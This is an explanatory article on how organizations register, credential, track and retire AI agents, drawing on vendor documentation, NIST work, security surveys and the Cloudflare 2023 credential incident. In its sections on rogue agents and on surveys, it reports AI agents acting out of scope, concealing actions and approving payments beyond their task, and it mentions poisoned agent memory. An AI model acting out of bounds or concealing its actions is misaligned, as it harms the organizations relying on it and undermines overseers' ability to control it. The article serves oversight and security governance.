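# Agent registries and decommissioning: how AI agents are enrolled, tracked, cut off and retired

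## AI agents, their credentials and their life cycle

An agent registry is the list of AI agents that an organization's other systems treat as authoritative. It records each agent's owner, purpose, permissions and status. Decommissioning is the planned retirement of an agent, which includes stopping it, removing its access, dealing with anything that depended on it and keeping its records. Both practices come from IT administration, where companies have long tracked employees' logins and the accounts that programs use. The older methods suit AI agents poorly because almost anyone in a company can create an agent, an agent chooses many of its own actions, and it can keep its access long after the work that justified it has ended.

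### What an agent is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it in almost the same terms. The model's choice of actions matters more than the limited supervision. Companies have run unattended software for decades, but a payroll script does the same thing to the same files every month. An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

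Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, from the documentation for its login and access service, Entra, names four components of an AI agent. The model makes the decisions. Tools (a database connection, a web search, an email function) let it act. Memory carries information from one step to the next, and an orchestration layer runs the other components in a loop. In each turn, the surrounding program gives the model a description of the available tools, the model produces a request to use one, and the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model for the next turn. Some agents can also start sub-agents, which each take on part of the job.

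An AI agent's model only produces requests. The program around it holds the keys and makes the calls, so the agent's ability to act depends on ordinary passwords, tokens and accounts. These can keep working after someone deletes the agent from its dashboard.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a company runs an "invoice agent", which matches suppliers' invoices with the company's purchase orders. To do that it has:

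- a token for the mailbox where invoices arrive
- an account of its own in the finance system
- an API key for the supplier database, which another automation also uses
- a key for the company that provides its AI model
- permission, delegated by one employee in accounts payable, to approve matched invoices on her behalf

The invoice agent starts two sub-agents for each batch of mail. One extracts the amounts from the attachments, and the other searches the purchase orders for a match. The invoice agent writes the results to a table, and a payment report listing what the company owes is generated from that table every Monday.

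### Credentials and delegation

When the invoice agent sends a request to the finance system, the system has to confirm who sent it (authentication) and check whether the sender may do what it asks (authorization). Even when the system is sure that a request comes from the invoice agent's account, it should refuse to change a supplier's bank details if the agent isn't authorized to do that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's decision to call a tool should never count as authorization, only as a proposal that something outside the model has to check.

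A credential is anything that proves an identity or grants permission. The simplest kind is the API key, a long secret string that one program sends to another with each request. Anyone who has the string gets the access it grants. Fisher and Galluzzo point out in NIST's *Back to the Future* that such keys do not prove identity, usually give access to all of a service's functions, and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs.

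Tokens allow finer control, and the usual system for issuing them is OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains it with the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the service her password, it could do anything she can do on the site until she changed the password, which would also cut off every other service she had given it to. With OAuth, she logs in to a separate authorization server and approves the request, and that server issues the printing service its own credential.

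An employee approves the invoice agent's access to the mailbox. The authorization server then issues an access token, which grants a certain scope ("read this mailbox") for a certain time, and the agent's program presents it to the mail service each time it fetches mail. When the access token expires, the mail service returns an error. The program then sends the authorization server a refresh token, a credential that usually lasts longer and goes to no other server, and gets a new access token in return. This last step is designed to work without a person, so a short-lived access token does not by itself limit how long the agent keeps its access.

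The shared API key causes the same problem that Hardt described with passwords. If the company cancels the key to cut off the invoice agent, it also cuts off the other automation. If a thief uses the key, the supplier database can't distinguish the thief from either program. The practice is common enough to appear in The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), which summarizes the main risks that OWASP, a security nonprofit, sees in non-human identities (the accounts and keys that software uses instead of a person). Another entry covers developers who use a program's account for manual work, which makes it hard to know who is accountable for what the account did. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies, advises giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys.

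The last item on the invoice agent's list is the employee's permission. The finance account gives the agent rights of its own, while the employee's permission lets it use some of hers, which is delegation. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, the agent is indistinguishable from the employee, and the finance system's log shows that she approved the invoice. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the agent and the employee it is acting for. The company's choice between the two will matter a great deal to someone investigating a wrong payment a year later. Impersonation is often more convenient. Fisher and Galluzzo report that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own personal or work credentials. Running an agent under a user's local account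 on a laptop has the same effect.

An agent can in turn delegate work to sub-agents. The sub-agent that reads attachments needs access only to them, so a careful design would give it a narrower credential than its parent's. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation, and it has to be built in deliberately. If the invoice agent hands its own tokens to both sub-agents, the one that opens files from strangers can also approve payments, and the finance system cannot distinguish the three agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a related loss, in which each handover compresses or drops some of the context, until a tool receives a request with a valid credential but no trace of the person whose task it was.

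### From creation to retirement

Papers divide an agent's life cycle differently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), which describes a trial with six agents on Amazon's cloud, moves an agent from draft to approved to published, and later to deprecated and then retired, with a 30-day grace period between the last two. The trial promoted real agents, but its deprecation case is hypothetical, which suggests that the field has paid more attention to deploying agents than to retiring them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists ten operations, including pausing, migrating and "quiescing", which means letting current work finish while accepting no more.

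The schemes differ mostly in purpose. The Amazon scheme tracks whether an agent is good enough to offer to others, and the ten operations manage running software. The four states are the most useful for accountability because none of them is "deleted". A suspended agent loses its access but may get it back. Retirement is permanent, but the record is kept, so an auditor can still find out what the agent was and who was responsible for it.

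Someone proposes and builds an agent, and the company enrolls it, names the people responsible and issues credentials. While the agent works, its tools, instructions and model change, and at times someone suspends it. Eventually, someone retires it. This life cycle looks a lot like employment. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a Help Net Security opinion piece by a writer from Sprinto, which sells compliance software, applies a departing engineer's exit checklist to an agent. The company revokes the agent's credentials, as it would collect an engineer's badge and close their logins. It reassigns any scheduled jobs or half-finished tasks, as a manager would reassign open tickets. It also keeps records, as HR keeps an employee's file, because people may challenge the agent's past decisions.

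The comparison with employees makes a good checklist, but it is a poor description of how companies keep track of agents. The personnel department can offboard people only because all of them joined through it, and agents have no single point of entry. An employee with a low-code tool (one that builds software from menus and plain-language instructions) can make an agent without an engineer or administrator, and no record of it will exist unless something requires one. Platforms can close some of this gap. When someone builds an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the system gives the agent an identity and records its maker as the sponsor, the person accountable for why it exists. But this doesn't cover a script on somebody's laptop with a pasted API key.

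An employee is one person, but *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Microsoft describes agents that last for minutes, or that automated workflows create and destroy thousands of times a day. This makes it harder to say when an agent has left. Stopping one running copy of the invoice agent leaves the configuration from which the next copy will start, and disabling the configuration may leave a copy running. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore separates an agent's lasting identity from its running instances, so that the agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority or its audit trail. An agent could instead have an identity that lasts only as long as a task. Booth and colleagues asked the public about this choice in February 2026.

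An agent's powers can grow without any action by its team, whereas a clerk who moves to a job with more power usually knows it, as does the clerk's manager. When the operator of a connected tool adds a function, the agent can now do something that no one considered when approving it. Surapani and colleagues want such additions to trigger a fresh approval. They also list reasons to revoke an agent's access that have no real counterpart when an employee leaves, including a change of model, a change of instructions and the discovery that someone has planted false information in the agent's memory.

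Credentials are the one respect in which agents could be easier to cut off than people. A company has to get a badge back from a former employee, but it can give an agent credentials that expire within an hour, which leaves little to collect. Nobody did this for the invoice agent, which has a refresh token and a shared API key.

### Shadow, orphaned, stale and rogue agents

People often confuse four problems that an AI agent can have. The agent may be missing from the registry, have no one responsible for it, keep its access after falling out of use, or act outside its bounds. The invoice agent can have any one of these problems without the others.

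| Condition | What has happened to the invoice agent | What is still in order |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | An employee built it and never enrolled it | She checks it every morning, the company relies on it, and it only matches invoices |
| Orphaned | Its owner and its sponsor have both left the company, and no one took over | It has a registry entry, works daily and keeps to its task |
| Stale | A new finance system does the matching, so the agent gets no more invoices, though its keys still work | It has a registry entry and a sponsor, and it does nothing improper |
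| Rogue | It approves invoices that match no order | It has a registry entry, an attentive sponsor and plenty of work |

These agents are distinguished because each needs a different response. The shadow agent may only need to be enrolled, and shutting it down could stop the company's payments. The orphaned agent needs a person responsible for it. The stale agent should be retired, and the rogue agent must be stopped at once, even if its records are in order.

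The field uses these terms more loosely. Surapani and colleagues call an agent a shadow agent if it is "not registered, owned, or governed", which merges the top two rows of the table. Many agents will fit both rows. But the employee who tends her unregistered agent every morning has not abandoned it, and a company that treats it as abandoned will misjudge both the danger and the remedy.

A shadow agent can use the access an employee gave it exactly as she intended, so being unregistered does not by itself make it rogue. If company rules forbid unregistered agents, there is some merit in saying that the agent has no authorization, but it is the employee who broke the rules, by running it.

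Staleness is harder to detect than it appears from the table. An agent that handles only year-end invoices is idle for eleven months without being stale. Conversely, if suppliers keep writing to the old mailbox after the new finance system takes over, the invoice agent will keep filling a table that nobody needs, and its logs will show regular activity. Activity is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent's work is still being used. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* uses "stale" in a different sense, for an agent whose last quality evaluation is more than seven days old.

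"Rogue" is the most contested of the four terms. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) reserves it for agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and lists the abuse of identities and privileges as a separate risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use it mainly for an agent that an attacker has compromised and that then corrupts others. Here the term covers both kinds of agent, as well as agents that are simply making errors, because someone who has to stop an agent partway through a run of bad payments seldom knows the cause yet.

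An agent can go out of bounds without breaking an access rule. The directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has wide rights over the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs, as its permissions allow. Similarly, the invoice agent's delegated permission lets it approve invoices, but its token doesn't encode the condition that an invoice must match an order. Unless somebody built a separate check, the finance system would accept a rogue approval. The agent's registry entry would not change.

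These conditions can also occur together. Suppose the responsible employees leave, the new finance system arrives, and the shared API key stays valid because the other automation still needs it. The invoice agent is now orphaned and stale, but still harmless. If someone then finds the key in an old log file and uses it to change suppliers' bank details under the agent's name, the company has nobody to ask whether the agent was supposed to be doing that.

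## What an agent registry is and what it records

With a registry, someone investigating those changed bank details could have looked up what the invoice agent was for and who was responsible for it. But vendors use the word for much more than an authoritative list of agents, and some products they sell as registries would not have helped.

### Four other things called a registry

Some registries are inventories that software builds by scanning. Microsoft's registry sync, a preview feature, works this way. An administrator gives it credentials for their company's accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce or Databricks, and it copies the agents it finds there into a single list. The main advantage of scanning is that nobody has to remember to report an agent. But a listing shows only that the agent existed at the last sync, not that anyone approved it.

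An identity directory lists accounts with their credentials and permissions. It would show that the invoice agent has an account in the finance system, but not that the agent matches invoices or whether anyone still needs it to.

A catalog, such as a public agent directory, helps people and other agents find an agent to use. Its entries are often "agent cards". *The Agent Registry*, part of a guide from the identity-security company Semperis, describes a card as a document that gives an agent's provider, address, skills and login requirements. Builders write cards for callers, so a card need not mention the keys that the agent itself holds.

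A package repository stores software for developers to download and keeps track of its versions. It has no entries for the agents built from that software, even if thousands of companies are running agents built from a single package. Pulumi, which makes tools for configuring cloud systems, calls its repository a registry. One package there creates records in a different kind of registry, the agent registry in HashiCorp's Vault.

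If a registry is authoritative, other systems change their behavior according to its record. A simple test is to delete an entry and see what happens. If an administrator deletes the invoice agent from a spreadsheet, the agent keeps matching invoices. By contrast, the gateway that Google Cloud puts between agents and the services they call denies all traffic by default, according to the company's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity*. In enforcement mode, it blocks calls even to internal services such as logging, unless the company using the gateway has registered the service and the agent has permission to use it.

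An authoritative list can still be wrong, and its errors do more harm than a spreadsheet's because they can stop work such as the Monday payment report, not just mislead readers. A list is also authoritative only for the systems that consult it. For example, the registry in HashiCorp's Vault controls access only to Vault.

### Vault's registry, field by field

Vault stores a company's passwords, keys and other secrets and gives them to authorized people and programs. HashiCorp added an agent registry as a preview in June 2026 and made it generally available in version 2.1 of the paid edition. Every client of Vault, human or program, can have an identity, called an entity, that links the client's logins and policies. The registry adds a second record to that identity. According to HashiCorp's *Use Vault with agentic AI*, the identity establishes who the client is, and the registry establishes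 whether the client is an approved agent and what limits apply to it.

HashiCorp's *Agent registry* lists eleven fields:

| Field | What it holds | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| ID | An identifier that Vault generates | None |
| Display name | A required name, unique within one section of Vault | None |
| Entity ID | The identity that the record governs | Makes that identity a registered agent |
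| Description | The agent's purpose (optional) | None |
| Owner | A person or team (optional) | None |
| Ceiling policies | The most the agent may do on someone else's behalf | Caps delegated requests |
| No default ceiling policy | A switch that leaves out two built-in policies | Changes the cap |
| Optional authorization details | A switch that lets the agent's tokens omit limits for the session | Can remove one check |
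| Local | Whether the record stays on one cluster of servers | Decides where the record exists |
| Creation time and last update | Two timestamps | None |

Each identity can have only one record, except that a local record can exist alongside a global one. Records have no field for status or expiry date, so an administrator who wants to suspend an agent without deleting its record has to do so elsewhere, for instance by disabling the identity.

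The owner field is plain text. HashiCorp requires the entity ID to match an existing identity but sets no such rule for the owner, so a former employee's name will stay there until somebody edits it. The field can also be blank, as it is in three of HashiCorp's own walkthroughs. One of these, a tutorial on a code-review agent, introduces a developer named Danielle as the agent's owner but includes her name only in the description. Microsoft's beta interface for agent registrations is stricter and requires either an owner or an application that manages the agent.

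### One request through the checks

The ceiling is the part of Vault's record that does the most work. It applies when an agent acts on behalf of a person, and it can only take permissions away. What the agent may do is the overlap of three sets:

allowed = (what the person may do) ∩ (the agent's ceiling) ∩ (what the session's token permits)

HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* shows how this works with Danielle's agent, which does a first review of her team's code changes. The agent needs a repository access token, stored in Vault, to fetch the code and post comments. Danielle's own policy lets her read and write repository tokens and production secrets, including a database password. The agent's ceiling limits it to reading repository tokens.

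Suppose the agent asks for the database password. Its request carries a signed token that names Danielle as the subject and the agent as the actor. Vault checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry, then looks up Danielle's identity, whose policy allows the read. Next it looks up the agent's identity, confirms that a registry record exists and applies the ceiling in that record. The ceiling doesn't cover production secrets, so Vault refuses the request, even though Danielle could read the password herself. Vault does not consider any policies attached to the agent's own identity.

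If the agent asks for the repository token instead, both policies allow it, but the session token also limits the agent to a list of paths and actions. In the tutorial, when that list covers only the production password, Vault refuses this request too. When the list covers the request, Vault releases the secret and logs the agent's name and the two policies that allowed it, Danielle's and the ceiling.

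The error from a refused request can show an operator whether an agent needs a better token or is trying to exceed its permanent limit, called its ceiling. In HashiCorp's *Set up OBO delegation*, a person may create, read, update, delete and list secrets. The agent's ceiling allows all of these except delete, and the session's token allows all of these except list, so the agent can only create, read and update. Vault blocks an attempt to delete with an error that names the ceiling. An earlier attempt to update, with a token that covered only create and read, produces a different error about the token.

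According to HashiCorp's tutorial, agents can do some of what the person can do, "but never all or more". The overlap between the person's policies and the agent's ceiling does prevent the agent from doing more than the person. However, an agent whose ceiling is as wide as the person's policies can still do everything the person can. If an agent has no ceiling policies at all, Vault denies every request it makes on someone's behalf. The built-in policies let an agent read its own record but not change it, so an agent working for an administrator can't use the administrator's rights to raise its own limit.

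The more serious gap is that the ceiling applies only to delegated requests. When an agent acts as itself, Vault checks the policies on its identity and ignores the ceiling. If the invoice agent fetched the finance system's password under its own identity every night, its ceiling would make no difference. The ceiling's scope is easy to misread. Pulumi's *AgentRegistration* (2026) describes it as a limit on the agent's permissions in general, and HashiCorp's tutorial has a troubleshooting entry for operators who change a ceiling and see no effect. Vault also doesn't control what happens after it releases a secret. Once Danielle's agent has the repository token, the code host controls what that token can do.

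### Identities without records

Vault's registry lists only the clients that someone has declared to be agents. Every record must have an identity, but an identity can exist without a record, and Vault then treats it as an ordinary client, outside the rules for agents. If someone gives the invoice agent a Vault username and password, as they would for a script, and never registers it, the ordinary policies on its identity still apply, but it has no ceiling and is not listed as an agent.

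OAuth logins are the exception. According to HashiCorp's *Vault OAuth resource server*, Vault rejects an OAuth token if the identity that must be registered has no record. That identity is the agent's in a delegated request and the requesting client's in a direct one.

If an administrator deletes an agent's record from HashiCorp's Vault, the agent's next OAuth request should fail, even if its token has not expired. Vault requires a record for every OAuth login and stores no session for these logins, so it repeats its checks at each request. This effect is inferred from those rules, because HashiCorp's API reference, *Agent Registry*, gives the delete command without describing how it affects access.

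Deleting an agent's record leaves its identity in place, along with the identity's policies and any other way of logging in. Danielle's agent has no policies of its own, so without its record it would have almost no access. The agent in HashiCorp's *Secure agentic workflows* has a policy on its identity that lets it read a set of secrets. If it also had a password login, it could keep reading them as an ordinary client after its record was deleted, and it would no longer appear on the list of agents. Deleting a record is a poor way to remove an agent from Vault unless the administrator also disables or deletes the identity.

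### Microsoft's two lists and Oracle's one

Microsoft keeps the two kinds of record in separate products. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* describes Agent 365 as the registry of all of a company's agents, including other vendors', while Entra Agent ID holds agents' identities and permissions. Each product can contain agents that the other lacks. Agents without an Entra identity appear only in Agent 365, and Microsoft warns that some blueprints (the templates from which Entra creates agent identities) may be missing from Agent 365 until someone registers them.

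Changes pass only from the registry to Entra. Semperis reports that when an administrator blocks an agent in the registry, Entra disables the agent's identity, so the agent can no longer get tokens. If the administrator disables the identity in Entra, the registry still shows the agent as available, and a user can try to run it, though its login should fail. Blocking an agent that has no Entra identity stops people from installing or using it in Microsoft 365. If that agent runs on another company's cloud with its own keys, those keys may still work after the block.

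In the spring of 2026, Microsoft moved its agent registry from Entra to Agent 365, retiring the Entra registry pages on May 1. Its April announcement, copied in *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) by the IT company itelio, said that agents' functionality would not change. In a later notice, *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), Microsoft said the old programming interface would begin to retire on June 15, 45 days after the new one launched. It warned that agents registered only through the old interface would stop functioning unless someone registered them again. Agents built in Microsoft's own tools, such as Copilot Studio, were exempt.

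A rule like this makes a registry highly authoritative, since a missing record is enough to turn an agent off. It also makes every agent depend on the registry. The agents most likely to miss the deadline were those with nobody looking after them. Turning off a stale agent would be a welcome cleanup, but turning off an orphaned agent that still produces the Monday payment report would cause an outage, with no one on hand who knows how to fix it.

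Oracle's AI Registry is broader. According to Goldstuck's *Oracle AI World*, a report from the company's 2026 conference, it covers agents and the tools, skills and servers they use, and records ownership, versions, dependencies, permissions and status. Vault's record has no separate fields for versions or dependencies. Oracle also presents the registry as a way for teams to find and reuse approved agents.

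Companies can register agents there that run on outside platforms such as Salesforce, but the Oracle executive TK Anand acknowledged to Goldstuck that the level of governance would differ. This is probably because Oracle does not run the outside agents. For agents on its own platform, it runs the software and automatically collects each tool call, the data the call touches and the user who started it. Two entries in the same list can therefore give very different degrees of control, so a registry that includes both kinds should show which agents it can stop. Oracle was still developing the part that enforces rules when it announced the registry, with release expected within months.

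### What counts as one agent

Anyone who keeps a list of agents has to decide when a changed agent is still the same one. In Vault, each record represents an identity. If the invoice agent's team replaces the model, rewrites the instructions and adds three tools, its record doesn't change, because it has no fields for any of those things. Changing the display name can have a larger effect. Vault's own interface lets an administrator rename an agent in place, but Pulumi's package deletes the record and creates a new one, so the record appears to have been created on the day of the renaming.

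There is a good case for tying an agent's record to its access, as Vault does. When the invoice agent gets a new model, it still has the same mailbox, the same finance account and the same employee's permission to approve invoices. Keeping one record gives an administrator one thing to shut off and an investigator one history to read. If every new set of instructions counted as a new agent, a team that edited them weekly would create about fifty records a year, and the history of one wrong payment might be spread across several of them.

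On the other hand, whoever approved the invoice agent approved it based on how it behaved at the time, and a new model may misread invoices that the old one handled correctly. This is why Surapani and colleagues include a change of model or instructions among the reasons to revoke an agent's access. A lasting record with numbered versions, each with its own approval, can meet both concerns. Oracle's version field is a step in that direction, and Microsoft's agent cards can also include a version. When an agent's purpose changes, a new record would be clearer than a heavily edited one. If the company moved the invoice agent to answering customers' complaints, for example, its description, owner and permissions would all be wrong.

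Sub-agents create the opposite problem, too many records. The invoice agent starts two for each batch of mail. With 50 batches a day and 250 working days, registering each sub-agent separately would produce 25,000 records a year from one agent, nearly all for programs that no longer exist. Having sub-agents share the parent's identity avoids this but again makes them hard to tell apart.

A workable compromise is to register each kind of sub-agent once. The invoice agent would need one record for the sub-agent that reads attachments and another for the sub-agent that searches purchase orders, each with its own ceiling. The limits for a single run can go into the token, as they do for Danielle's agent, and expire with it. Microsoft's *Agent identity deletion* describes a similar pattern, in which one blueprint is the parent of the agent identities created from it, so a company can review the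 blueprint and still disable one of its agents. A sub-agent should get its own record if it keeps running after its task ends or holds access that no existing record describes.

In a February 2026 concept paper for the US agency NIST, Booth and colleagues put many of the same questions to industry. They ask what metadata is essential to an agent's identity, whether it should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. The standards they propose to try suit different kinds of identity. SCIM, which automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, suits an agent with a lasting record, while SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software and so suits an individual copy of an agent. The project would cover agents inside a company and, for now, leave out agents from untrusted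 outsiders.

Comments on the concept paper closed on April 2, 2026. The planned result is a practice guide based on working examples from the laboratories of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). By November the center had published a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and begun taking feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper has "AI". The center still described the project as potential. Vendors have meanwhile decided for their own customers which metadata is essential. Vault requires a name and an identity, while Microsoft requires a name and either an owner or a managing application.

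## Why an organization needs an authoritative list of its agents

A company may use both Vault's registry and Microsoft's, along with a dozen other platforms that keep their own lists. Each platform records only its own agents. The argument for having one list that takes precedence over the others is that nobody can attribute, review or stop an agent's action without knowing which agent took it and who is accountable for that agent.

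### From an action to a responsible person

Suppose the finance system's log shows that the invoice agent's account approved a payment that matches no order. Investigators then need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted, according to an update on technical safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

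A clerk can reverse a wrong payment without knowing what approved it, and an engineer can prevent more of them by disabling the finance account. But unless they know which agent was responsible, they can't stop only that program, find the other payments it approved under an employee's name, or ask someone whether it was supposed to be approving them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares an agent's ID to the process ID in an operating system, which lets an administrator restrict one program and leave the rest running. Knowing which agent acted therefore matters most for precision, because a company without that information can still stop the agent but may have to stop a lot of other things too.

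Good logs might be enough if every agent had its own identity and every token named both the agent and the person it was working for, since each log entry would then identify both. But few companies seem to have this yet. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security staff by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that does security research and training. The identity-software company Aembit paid for the survey, in which 43% said their agents use shared service accounts and 31% said agents run under people's own identities. In another survey, described in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome.

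Those figures describe present habits, which better logging could change. But even perfect logs would record only what an account did, not what purpose somebody approved the agent for or who took over when its owner left. An inactive agent leaves no entries, so a stale agent with a working key won't appear in recent logs, though it is one of the things a cleanup most needs to find. Logs are also often hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs are large, repetitive and fragmented, and that tools may act outside the monitored part of the system.

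### What each platform records

The invoice agent illustrates the second premise. The mail service, the finance system, the supplier database and the model provider each have a record of one of its accounts or keys. Even if all four records are accurate, nobody reading only one of them would learn that the same agent uses all four accounts or keys.

Software that searches for agents also misses some of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why. A network monitor can detect an encrypted connection to an AI provider but not which program opened it, and it detects nothing when the model runs on the employee's own machine. A detector on the laptop can identify the program but can't detect agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud. A list of installed software leaves out an agent that is just a script of a few dozen lines, because it has no installer.

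*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten practitioners and domain experts. Almost all agreed that an organization first needs an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Both researchers work at Credo AI, a governance-software company, and ten interviews can't show how common this view is.

### How many agents go unnoticed

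The most direct evidence on unknown agents comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals conducted in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents and managing their access, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the alliance's analysts, who analyzed the responses. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one previously unknown agent, and 41% had done so more than once, according to the alliance's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Yet 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents. Some 65% had had an incident related to an agent. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retire them fully.

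The first figure is the share of respondents who reported finding AI agents they hadn't known about, although the press release's headline describes it as 82% of enterprises that "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The other 18% may have had no unknown agents, or may never have looked. The survey is good evidence that agents commonly escape notice for a while, but it can't show how many are unnoticed now, because respondents can't report agents that nobody has found.

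The contrast between 82% and 68% is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. At least half of all respondents (68 + 82 − 100 = 50) were confident and had recently been surprised. Some of them were surely overconfident, but others may have been confident because they had just installed a scanner and dealt with what it found. Separating the two would require comparing each company's list with an independent count. The 65% also doesn't show that unlisted agents cause the incidents, since an approved and well-documented agent can expose data too.

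The same alliance got a lower figure a few months earlier. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of 445 respondents, surveyed in September and November 2025, had had a security incident involving an agent. Zenity, another agent-security company, paid for that survey. If both samples were random, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, and this one is 18. Incidents may have become more common in the meantime, but the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents probably explain part of the gap. Other surveys asked about agents acting out of bounds. The figure was 65% of 202 respondents in Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, and 49.8% in a survey described by ITPro, which counted suspected as well as confirmed cases. Sellers of security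 products were behind all of these surveys, so their agreement that the problem is common is some evidence, but not independent evidence.

The surveys are most useful on whether companies have a list of their agents, because respondents are well placed to know this. In the survey Infosecurity Magazine reports, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of agents. In the Zenity survey, only 15% said more than three quarters of their agents have a defined owner.

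*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports an example that the president of the security company CrowdStrike gave at a conference in September. A Fortune 500 customer had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 running on its employees' machines. This is a single case, and CrowdStrike was selling the software that counted the agents. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as one agent. If the 18,000 are copies of a few coding assistants on thousands of laptops, and the 300 are distinct agents that somebody reviewed, the two numbers measure different things.

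### Retirement debt

The alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that keep their permissions and credentials after their intended use ends. Abandoned pilots are one source. In the survey reported by Infosecurity Magazine, companies had paused indefinitely or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots, and many of those pilots still had their original credentials and production access.

Canale and Soulis model how such a debt could grow. Agents leave behind scripts and automations, some of which are agents themselves and create more. Suppose these creations add 10% to the stock of unapproved tools each month, while 5% of the stock disappears through deliberate retirement or neglect. The stock then grows by 5% a month even if employees make nothing new. If the company retires more tools, so that 15% disappear each month, and employees with agents each create half a tool a month, the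 stock levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee. The numbers are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast agents' creations multiply on their own. Whatever the actual rates are, a company can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found.

### Four credentials at Cloudflare

The same debt built up with ordinary service accounts before AI agents were common. On October 18, 2023, Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their traffic, found an intruder in its account at Okta, the service that handled its employees' logins. Attackers had broken into Okta and stolen a set of Cloudflare's credentials. In a post that month, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported that quick detection and response had contained the attack.

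In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas give the company's own account of what followed. Cloudflare had meant to replace all of the thousands of leaked credentials, but it did not replace four of them, an access token and three service accounts, because it mistakenly believed they were unused. One gave remote access to the company's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki and bug reports, and another had administrator rights over the bug database.

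The intruder began probing on November 14 and got into the Atlassian system the next day. On November 16 the intruder used one of the service accounts to create a user account that looked like a normal employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare removed the service account. By the time an automated alert went off on November 23, the intruder had opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug tickets and copied 76 code repositories to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare disabled the service account 35 minutes after the alert, found the fake account 48 minutes after that and removed the last of the intruder's software the next day. No customer data was affected. The company then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and examined 4,893 systems, making this work its highest priority for over a month.

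Cloudflare seems to have known that the four credentials existed but wrongly believed that nothing used them. TechTarget reported that the reason for the mistake was unclear. A record of each credential's purpose and whom to ask about it would have given the team a way to check, though someone could have wrongly marked the credentials "unused" there too. Even if the belief had been true, it was a poor reason to leave the credentials in place, because cancelling an unused key breaks nothing. If Cloudflare had cancelled every credential it could not account for, it would have shut the intruder out despite its mistake.

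### One list or several

The two premises show that an organization needs to bring its partial records together, but not that it needs to keep them all in one database. The team that runs a platform usually keeps the best record of the agents on it, and if the lists are separate, an outage in one need not take down the others. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs, including a central registry, a company directory and a distributed index, and finds trade-offs among central control, enterprise governance and resilience. In *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance doubts that any single control point can keep up, since employees create agents in so many places.

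Several equal lists can disagree, as Microsoft's two sometimes do about a disabled agent. Six lists make 15 pairs that might conflict, and each pair needs a rule for which record prevails. If a seventh list overrides all six, there are only six links to check. The seventh needs little more than the four facts that the practitioners named and a pointer to the platform that holds the full record. This supports having one authoritative list of which agents exist and who answers for them, with the details kept wherever they are easiest to maintain. That conclusion is weaker than the original one, but probably more practical.

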